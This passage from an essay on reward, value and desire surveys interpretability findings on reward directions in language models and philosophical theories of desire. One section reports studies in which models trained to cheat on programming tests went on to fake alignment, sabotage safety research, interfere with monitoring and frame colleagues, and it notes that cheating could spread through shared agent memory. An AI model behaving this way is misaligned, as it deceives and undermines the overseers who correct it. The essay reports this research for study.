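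A network's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Han and colleagues averaged the activity on moves that led to the ruler and compared it with the activity on other moves. The difference is a direction in that space. They found a direction for punishment in the same way, and after training the two directions were nearly opposite.

The researchers then added each direction to the network's activity while the model did tasks unrelated to mazes. Adding the punishment direction made the model describe itself more negatively, express more doubt, refuse more requests and repeatedly abandon its lines of reasoning. The reward direction had the opposite effects. The punishment and reward directions also corresponded to unpleasant and pleasant emotion words, respectively, and distinguished wrong from right answers to mathematics questions.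 Han and colleagues call the line between the two directions a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, but they do not claim that the model feels anything.

Swapping the emoji made no difference, so the effects came from the rewards and not from the meaning of rulers. The same directions also worked when the researchers added them to models that had not been trained on the maze, including models trained only to predict text. Reward training therefore seems to have connected the maze to a distinction between success and failure that the model already had.

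This weakens one apparent likeness between models and animals. A rat may become hesitant because of punishment and its innate responses to it, while a punished model may become hesitant because it learned from people, who write hesitantly when things go badly. Han and colleagues found much the same effects when they replaced reward with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of what to do. The axis therefore isn't evidence that reward in particular creates something like emotion.

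Africa found the opposing directions in two Qwen models that learned the maze. The cosine of the angle between the directions, which is −1 if they are exactly opposite and 0 if they are unrelated, was −0.54 for the smaller model and −0.86 for the larger one. It was 0.09 for a Llama model that did not master the maze, and 0.15 for the larger Qwen model early in its training. The directions seem to become opposed as a model learns the task, although one unsuccessful model is weak evidence for this.

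An animal that was often rewarded for reaching a ruler might become attracted to rulers. Han doubts that the trained models like the ruler outside the maze, but says the team did not study this rigorously. If Han is right, reward can affect how a model behaves in general without giving it a lasting desire for the thing that accompanied the reward.

### Value and prediction errors inside a model

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a related direction without any reward training. The researchers wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only "+1" or "−1" as feedback. They recorded the activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it processed these conversations, and compared its activity on the words just after the player had satisfied the rule with its activity on the words just before.

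The direction also applied to other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, activity along it was higher when the model went on to say that its answer was correct, and dropped just before the model changed its approach. Increasing this activity made the model persist, and decreasing it made the model backtrack. The activity is close to value in the RL sense, because it estimates partway through an attempt how likely the attempt is to succeed.

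Jiang and colleagues then tested whether training on preferences changes this estimate. They trained each of 50 copies to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The favoured word had the highest value in 21 per cent of trials before training, about what chance would predict, and in 36.2 per cent afterwards. When they asked these models to use their favourite word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments in their code, as the more confident models had done.

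The value of the word "grapefruit" did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's message, and artificially raising its value there did not make the model choose it more often. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in its own answer more than the attraction of the word. It therefore seems to differ from a rat's desire for sugar, since a sugar cue attracts the rat before the rat has done anything.

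Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals in individual units of the network, which they call neurons. They trained a small separate program to predict from a model's activity whether its answer would be correct. Less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer contained nearly all the information the program needed. In one model, they silenced the top 1 per cent of neurons in one layer at a time, testing four layers. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent when they silenced the same number of random neurons. Silencing the top neurons hardly changed factual recall in the one layer where they tested it.

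The researchers also found what they call dopamine neurons in the model. After each paragraph of a solution, they had the model finish the problem many times to estimate its chance of success. If that chance rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the paragraph had a prediction error of 0.5. The activity of a small group of neurons was enough to predict these errors. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake. Using such predictions to pick the best of four candidate continuations at each step raised average accuracy across three models to 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random picks.

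The evidence only partly supports the comparison with dopamine. In rats, an artificial burst of dopamine changes what the animal learns. Xu and colleagues showed that a model's activity contains information about errors, but they didn't show that the model learns from it, and its weights don't change while it solves a problem. They also call the silencing experiments preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may just be unusually active. These signals support the claim that people and machines both represent something like value, but they don't show that both learn from reward in the same way.

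### When a narrow reward changes wider behaviour

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) rewarded a model for the points it earned in repeated games against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. The model then behaved more selfishly in the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much to share with someone who has no say. Its answers to questionnaires about social preferences and narcissism changed in the same direction.

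The reward may have made the language model more likely to imitate one of the many greedy people its training text describes, whereas if a person changed in this way, we might say that winning had made her greedy. Such a change can also happen without reward. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code went on to give malicious advice and to say that humans should be enslaved.

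Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward can have similar effects in the company's own training tasks. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to cooperate with hackers, frame colleagues and interfere with monitoring, according to a list quoted in mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025). *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a summary of the study, reports that the model pretended to share its developers' aims in 50 per cent of responses and sabotaged safety research in 12 per cent of cases.

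When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but the cheating no longer spread to other kinds of bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, describes this method as a way to improve a model's later conduct when its training signal is flawed.

The policy-gradient rule may explain why the description matters. Reward makes an action more likely in a given situation, and the instructions are part of the situation. If they forbid cheating, rewarding it has to strengthen whatever in the network leads the model to cheat despite them, which may include a general disregard for instructions. If they permit cheating, an obedient model will cheat anyway, so its character needs to change less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that people are similar. A child who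 is good at bluffing in a card game won't necessarily become a liar, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is part of the game.

Other experiments found less spread. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), models that learned to cheat from reward alone picked up tricks suited to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones elsewhere, but they did not become generally malicious. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating instead of with reward. These models also invented new ways to cheat, and in some cases became more broadly misaligned. Cheating therefore seems to lead readily to other cheating, but whether it leads to sabotage or malice depends on the model, its earlier training and what the cheating appears to mean.

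That dependence on meaning has no clear counterpart in the experiments on rats and pigeons. Animals extend what they have learned to situations that look or sound similar, whereas the models extended what they had learned to behaviour that resembled cheating mainly in how people would judge it morally. The models could have learned about such judgements only from text.

### Copying without any reward

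A model can also pick up behaviour from other models after its training has ended. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a memory that every copy of a model can read and add to. Ideas that lead copies to write them down again will spread through this memory, much as customs spread among people, without any change to the model's weights.

Mallen and Shlegeris consider current discussion of such processes quite speculative, but cheating could plausibly spread this way. An agent that finds a record of a teammate's cheating might take it as a sign of how agents behave in that setting, or might simply continue the pattern in the preceding text, as it was originally trained to do. In either case, it could begin to cheat without ever having been rewarded for it.

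If agents copy mainly for these reasons, they should copy the teammate's cheat about as often whether or not it succeeded. If they learn from the teammate's reward instead, they should copy a cheat less often after seeing a grader reject it.

Children pay attention to what happens to the person they copy. In a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished imitated the attack less than those who saw the adult rewarded or saw no consequences. But when Bandura offered the children treats for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. The groups had learned the behaviour equally well, and seeing the punishment had affected only whether they performed it.

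## Philosophical arguments about reward and desire

Experiments can show what a learner pursues, what it reacts to and which signals change its behaviour, but whether it desires anything also depends on what a desire is. When the woman with the broken phone borrows a laptop to look for messages, she is acting to get a message, the thought of one pleases her, and finding one would produce a learning signal in her brain. Philosophers disagree about which of these three facts makes her state a desire.

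### Is desire a kind of learning?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This explains why the woman turns to a laptop, whereas a habit of reaching into her pocket would not. Warren Quinn objected with the example of Radioman, an imaginary man who turns on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from it. He acts to get the radios on, yet it seems wrong to say he desires it. People also have desires that no action could serve, such as the desire never to have been born.

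The main rival theory, which Smithies defends in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, is that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it. On this theory Radioman has no desire, because imagining a radio playing gives him no pleasure. The theory also explains how people know what they want. Someone deciding whether to have another glass of wine imagines drinking it and notices how the thought feels. To learn what other people want, she would have to ask or watch them. And it allows for desire without action, as in Galen Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather but cannot act.

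Timothy Schroeder rejected both theories in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and developed an alternative with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They compare desire to water, which people recognise by its look and taste but which is water because of its chemical structure. People likewise recognise a desire by its effects on action, feeling and attention, and Schroeder argues that all these effects have a common cause in the brain's reward system. On this reward theory of desire, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. A reward here is a state of affairs that drives reward learning, not the number that measures it.

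*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) repeats Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back in rhythm with his partner, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, then he desired her smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval. He still has this desire when he is asleep, because it consists in his reward system being organised so that perceiving a sign of her approval would produce the signal.

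Schroeder argues against the action theory that habits and intentions also move people to act, so moving someone to act can't be what makes a state a desire. Experiments on mice by Greenstreet and colleagues support the distinction, because dopamine in the tail of the striatum strengthened a movement without making the mice seek out the place where they received it. An animal with only this signal would resemble Radioman. Against the pleasure theory, Schroeder argues that mild depression dulls people's pleasures more than their desires. A depressed father may feel little when his daughter does well but want her to as much as ever.

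Smithies answers that depression can block a disposition without removing it, just as packing can keep a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. In one example, a depressed woman asks a bartender not to change the channel during a match, even though watching it leaves her numb. The reply is fair, but it makes the pleasure theory harder to test, since an observer can't easily tell a blocked disposition from one that no longer exists.

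### Objections to the reward theory

The reward theory implies that a creature could desire sunny days without ever feeling glad about one or doing anything to bring one about, as long as it represented sunny days and learned from them in the right way. Many philosophers find this absurd. Schroeder can reply that everyday ideas about desire don't settle its nature, just as everyday ideas about water didn't reveal its chemistry. But this reply works only if the reward system is, as he believes, the single cause of the feelings and actions we associate with desire.

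The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire* gives reasons to doubt Schroeder's theory. Dopamine neurons respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and about 14 per cent of them fire at unpleasant events such as pain. Later work strengthens the objection by showing that dopamine in rats rises at surprising sounds that have never predicted anything good. If those responses count as reward signals, the theory implies that the rats desired the sounds. If they don't, Schroeder needs a way to identify reward signals without already knowing what the rat wants.

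The review also objects to Schroeder's treatment of hunger. He concludes that because an appetite for food comes and goes, people want food only as a means to a stable condition of the body, which they desire for its own sake. This view resembles homeostatic reinforcement learning, which explains well why food reinforces behaviour, but it is a far-fetched description of what a hungry child wants when she reaches for a bread roll.

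A variation on Quinn's example raises another difficulty for the reward theory. Suppose Radioman is the same except that his brain produces a learning signal whenever a radio comes on. The reward theory implies that he now desires radios to be on. Pober concedes that this is a fair worry. Smithies would say that Radioman still has no reason to turn on radios, because the prospect doesn't appeal to him. Mice in a similar situation came to favour a port that gave them dopamine in the ventral striatum. The signal therefore makes an animal behave as though it wants something, but the mice can't report whether the prospect of the port appealed to them.

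Haas objects that the theory covers only what people want for its own sake, not what they want as a means. She proposes that to desire something is to attribute either reward or expected value to it, usually unconsciously. On this view, someone can desire to grind coffee beans because grinding has expected value as a step towards coffee. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, questions whether a person's values are stored quantities of either kind.

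### Received or expected reward

Pober accepts that desire belongs to the reward system but thinks Schroeder and Arpaly chose the wrong part of it. In one example, Marge has never tasted frog legs and feels sick at the thought of them, but she tries one to be polite and loves it. In another, Homer unwraps a candy bar he adored as a child, his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. Schroeder and Arpaly's theory implies that Marge had desired frog legs all along, because they gave her a reward, and that Homer didn't desire the candy he was unwrapping, because it gave him none.

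Schroeder and Arpaly could say that Marge desired a certain taste and didn't know that frog legs had it. Pober finds it simpler to identify desire with *expected* reward. On this view, desiring something means that one's reward system predicts it will be rewarding, whatever one consciously believes. Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move someone before she gets what she wants, but the reward system registers a received reward only afterwards.

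Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but they differ in what the person should do when the world doesn't match that content. If the day is overcast, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, her desire would give her a reason to use it.

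The reply is convincing, and the revised theory is closer to how people ordinarily speak. But the revised theory has more trouble explaining the salt-deprived rats. They had learned to expect only something disgusting from the salt lever, yet they ran to it the first time they saw it after being deprived of salt. On the original theory, they desired salt because their bodies would now treat it as a reward. Pober's version works only if the reward system can calculate a new expectation from the body's current state instead of relying on a stored value.

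### What plays the part of reward in a person?

A theory that explains desire by reward also has to identify what serves as reward in people. In a standard RL model, reward is a number that the agent uses to update its value estimates, and it also defines the agent's goal. De Font-Reaulx considers two common views of what human reward is and finds problems with both.

Many neuroscientists assume that reward is an innate signal triggered by food, sex or bodily harm. Such signals are simple and stable enough to drive temporal-difference learning. But if people ultimately pursue these signals, a scientist's work and a parent's love are only indirect ways to get them. A person would then do best to spend her life pressing a button that produced the signals directly. Most people regard such behaviour, like compulsive phone scrolling, as a sign that something has gone wrong.

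A defender could make the view less crude by adding innate rewards for company, curiosity and other people's happiness, as Byrnes does. Love would then no longer be a means to food, but it would still be a means to a reward signal, and the button would still be the best choice.

On the second view, the reward is the achievement of goals, including goals that people acquire. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from the homeostatic idea that reward is progress towards a set point, and suggest that people form further set points for things such as financial stability, health and moral worth. Suppose a man is 3 units short of his goal for savings and 4 short of his goal for health. If the two shortfalls combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, his distance from his goals is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of progress brings a larger reward for health, where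 he is further behind, than for savings. Improving his health by one unit reduces the distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while adding one unit of savings reduces it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53.

This view accounts for people who work tirelessly to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain with nothing to gain except finishing. It also fits the experiments in which an arbitrary image became rewarding because it was the current goal. And on this view, a parent can care about her child's happiness for its own sake.

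De Font-Reaulx's main objection is a regress. Acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning requires a standard of success. If that standard is another goal, the person must have acquired that one too, or been born with it. Juechems and Summerfield say that people form set points as they learn, but they don't explain why people form one set point rather than another. If innate rewards guide the choice, their view depends on the innate account. De Font-Reaulx also doubts that proving a theorem and eating sugar play the same role in learning.

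### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, is that reward signals are evidence about how good things are. In de Font-Reaulx's comparison with sight, light from a tree produces a signal in the eye, which the brain uses to estimate a fact about the tree, its distance, rather than a fact about the eye. Similarly, a meal produces a reward signal, which the brain uses to estimate what de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, the quantity that people are trying to achieve. *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx's dissertation, develops this view and argues that rational agents don't determine an option's value any more than they determine its weight.

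The mathematics of learning hardly changes if rewards are signals of value rather than value itself. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 2 and produces signals of 1, 3 and 2 on different days. The signals average 2, so a temporal-difference learner that uses them as rewards ends up with the right estimate. If a sweet drink is also worth 2 but always produces a signal of 5, the same learner will overestimate its value for as long as it relies on the signal alone.

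This view handles the button case well. Pressing the button produces false evidence, and someone who knows this can discount it, as she discounts the bent look of a stick in water. The view also explains how reading about a donut's calories can make someone want the donut less without any new reward. But the stick still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and a craving may likewise persist after a person judges it misleading.

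The charge that love and science become mere means is harder to assess. They are no longer means to a signal, but de Font-Reaulx holds that every motive aims at the expected amount of basic value, so a mother's concern for her child still depends on an estimate of something more general. This need not make the child a means, since a person who finds a painting beautiful isn't using the painting to obtain beauty. The regress disappears because the target stays fixed while the estimates change.

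This account leaves basic value itself obscure. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, and gives the example of Kurt, who pursues holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. But if nothing fixes how much basic value a drink has, it is unclear what makes the signal of 5 wrong. We also correct our eyes by using our hands, whereas a person who distrusts the taste of sugar has to rely on her fear of illness, which other reward signals have shaped. She can use the other signals to correct one of them, but not to correct an error they all share. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has tuned people to read the signals in ways that are good for them, but leaves open what, if anything, makes the estimates accurate.

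### Can a reward learner change what it ultimately wants?

Sripada (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that a reinforcement learning agent can't learn to prefer an option that its reward ranks lower. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It might pick grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. But if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. It also can't learn to put grapes first, because it learns by correcting its values to match the reward. According to Sripada, the same holds throughout machine learning, where something sets the standard of success and the learner adjusts everything else to meet it.

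Sripada considers several possible solutions. A designer could let the agent learn its own reward function, but the agent would need a fixed higher-order reward to judge the candidates. The designer could instead give the agent the abstract aim of doing whatever morality requires. Such an agent might reflect on its habit of deceiving others for gain and give it up. But an agent with the abstract aim of serving its selfish interests could follow the same reasoning without being moved to change.

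A more interesting reply is that learners with different starting rewards might converge, just as people who start with different opinions tend to agree once they have enough evidence. Sripada answers that an opinion corresponds to a learned value, which does improve with experience, rather than to a reward. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which evidence corrects opinions, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

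The argument depends on the words "accurate" and "no mistakes". The agent that ran past the coin skilfully and persistently pursued something other than its reward, but Sripada would say its values were inaccurate. The conclusion therefore applies to a learner that has got everything right, and we can infer less from it about what an actual learner will come to pursue.

### How a person becomes attached to a football team

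People can come to care about new things. Sripada's example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, who as a boy watches the team with his father and friends. He finds companionship and displays of athletic skill innately rewarding. A process of attachment connects these rewards with the team, and from then on the team itself is a source of reward signals. On this account, the basis that guides attachment is fixed, but what a person ends up caring about is not.

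Schroeder has a similar explanation of a child's love for its mother. Her presence regularly comes before a full stomach and a dry bottom, and he thinks reward learning then tends to make the child want her presence for its own sake, whether or not the child knows she is useful. But ordinary reward learning would only give her presence a stored value, which would fade if she stopped bringing food and comfort.

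The standard algorithms have no way for experience to add to the sources of reward, and Sripada's attachment process would provide one. It would explain why Allport's banker longs for the sea. It would also lead us to expect that a fan who has lost his father and now watches alone will stay interested if the team has become a source of reward. If the team had only a stored value, his interest should gradually fade, unless the football is enough to keep him watching. Sripada suggests that statistical methods for inferring hidden causes could give a rough account of the process, but nobody has yet shown that attachment works this way.

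Attachment also weakens the claim that a learner can't change what it ultimately wants. Two brothers with the same innate basis for attachment could become devoted to different teams, people or causes, and neither would say that what he really wants is companionship in general. Sripada nevertheless concludes that an agent with a bad reward function isn't truly responsible for its bad actions, because it could neither knowingly and competently choose otherwise nor learn to do so. Whether this applies to people depends on whether they are entirely reinforcement learners, which Sripada regards as an open empirical question.

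### Agents that set their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that chooses its own goals. Reaching the current goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The agent picks the goal g for which it can expect the most positive surprise:

U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g)

Here V(g) is the value the agent would obtain by pursuing the goal, and V̂(g) is its current estimate of that value. Suppose a girl knows that she can always touch a low shelf and can never touch the ceiling. Both goals have a U of 0. She would reach a middle shelf in six tries out of ten but expects to reach it in only two, so its U is 0.4 and she tries for it. As she learns what she can do, her estimate rises to 0.6, U falls to 0, and she loses interest and moves on to something else.

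An agent that could choose its rewards might treat everything as rewarding and do nothing. Gershman's rule discourages this, because an agent that expected reward everywhere would never be pleasantly surprised.

But the girl would have to know that her estimate was too low, and if she knew that, she could correct it. Gershman handles this by assuming that the estimate stays fixed or changes slowly while the agent chooses, and acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

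Gershman cites an experiment with four- and five-year-olds. Most took a pencil within easy reach when adults asked them to fetch one from the wall, but they preferred pencils they had to jump for when adults invited them to play. Adults do similar things, such as cleaning three office windows in 9.14 seconds to set a world record. These cases show that people adopt arbitrary goals and pursue them efficiently. They are weaker evidence for the formula, since children may jump because jumping is fun.

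The formula fits Allport's reply to McDougall that a skill motivates a person only while she is learning it. But it doesn't explain why the banker would keep longing for a life he knows well. Gershman also describes a version that combines surprise with ordinary value, so that a familiar goal could keep some of its appeal.

Gershman's agent doesn't refute Sripada, because its rule for choosing goals never changes. Gershman points out that any such agent is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary one with a larger set of states. They disagree about what counts as an ultimate aim. The window cleaner wants the record, and it would be odd to tell him that he really wants a prediction error. If an ultimate aim is something a person pursues without being able to give a further reason, then people's ultimate aims change often, even if a fixed rule governs the changes.

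### What an artificial agent could desire

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial RL systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Butlin also thinks it reasonable to say that systems act for reasons when they use a model of their environment to search ahead. Such a system can take a path because it predicts where the path leads. REINFORCE does not provide this kind of prediction to an agent that only presses a lever.

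Being an agent doesn't settle whether a system has desires, and the theories disagree even about the simple agent that ran past the coin.

| What desire consists in | What the agent would desire |
|---|---|
| A disposition to act on beliefs about how to get something | To reach the right-hand end, if it has beliefs at all |
| A disposition to feel pleasure | Nothing, unless it can feel pleasure |
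| Treating something as a reward | Probably nothing, because the game detects the coin and the network doesn't |
| Attributing reward or expected value | To be next to the wall, which its critic valued most |

Once a chatbot's weights are fixed, nothing it represents can change them through reward learning. The reward theory therefore implies that the chatbot has no desires of the kind the theory describes, however persistently it works towards a goal. Anyone who finds this implausible has a reason to prefer a theory based on action or expected value.

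Butlin (2026), in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what a system would need, besides consciousness, for its experiences to feel good or bad. Butlin argues that it needs a state that picks out something present or imagined and motivates the system to respond to it as good or bad, for example by approaching it or learning to avoid it. The state probably must also feed into further thinking rather than trigger the action directly, since an animal conditioned to turn left at a junction isn't evaluating anything merely by turning.

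In ordinary training, a simple network does not meet these conditions by receiving a reward. The reward arrives after the network has turned its input into an action, and it changes the weights, which affects only how the network processes later inputs. Unlike a dog tasting a treat, the network never registers the reward as good.

Butlin allows exceptions. In algorithm distillation, the network's input includes its earlier observations, actions and rewards, so it can connect a reward with what it did and act differently. A language model that reads its scores in a conversation seems to be in the same position. Butlin also considers AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. One of its networks evaluates imagined future positions, which affects the choice of move, without any reward or learning at the time. Networks that output a value for each action are a weaker case, because those values come at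 the end of evaluation, and Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation. Ongoing reward training is therefore not enough for evaluative states, and it isn't clearly necessary either. Butlin suspects that evaluative states in language models owe more to modelling human characters than to reward training, which agrees with the finding that the directions for reward and punishment also work in models trained only on text.

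### Compulsions and genuine desires

Some patients with Parkinson's disease say that the urge to gamble, which began with their medicine, isn't really theirs. The distinction between genuine desires and mere urges matters most to philosophers who think that a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants. If Radioman's urge to turn on radios counts as a desire, then every radio he turns on improves his life. To avoid this result, many of these philosophers count only genuine desires and leave out compulsions.

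It is hard to say what makes a desire genuine. Harry Frankfurt emphasised people's desires about their own desires, which suggests that a compulsion is an urge a person wishes she didn't act on. But someone woken by a drunk in the street may want to shout at him and wish not to act on that urge, because he might throw rocks at her window. Her anger is still her own. A test based on attraction also fails, because the slot machine does excite the patients, so their urge would count as genuine even though they disown it.

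The reward theories disagree about how strongly an addict desires a drug. Suppose a drug gives someone a reward of 2, but repeated use has led her reward system to predict 8. For Arpaly and Schroeder, she desires the drug only to the extent of 2. The rest of its pull is a distortion in her predictions, so they think she is less to blame for acting on it. On Pober's revision, the prediction is the desire, so she desires the drug very much, and any excuse for her must rest on something else. Both views start from the same evidence about addiction, which can't show which of them is right.

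*AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* applies the same distinction to machines. If genuine desires required conscious feeling, an AI system without consciousness could have desires whose fulfilment did it no good. The paper finds that existing accounts of genuine desire fit poorly with people's judgements about particular cases, and proposes two others. Both imply that any AI system that can have desires can have genuine ones. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, also argues that if fulfilling a being's desires is good for it, some beings with no capacity for consciousness can fare well or badly.
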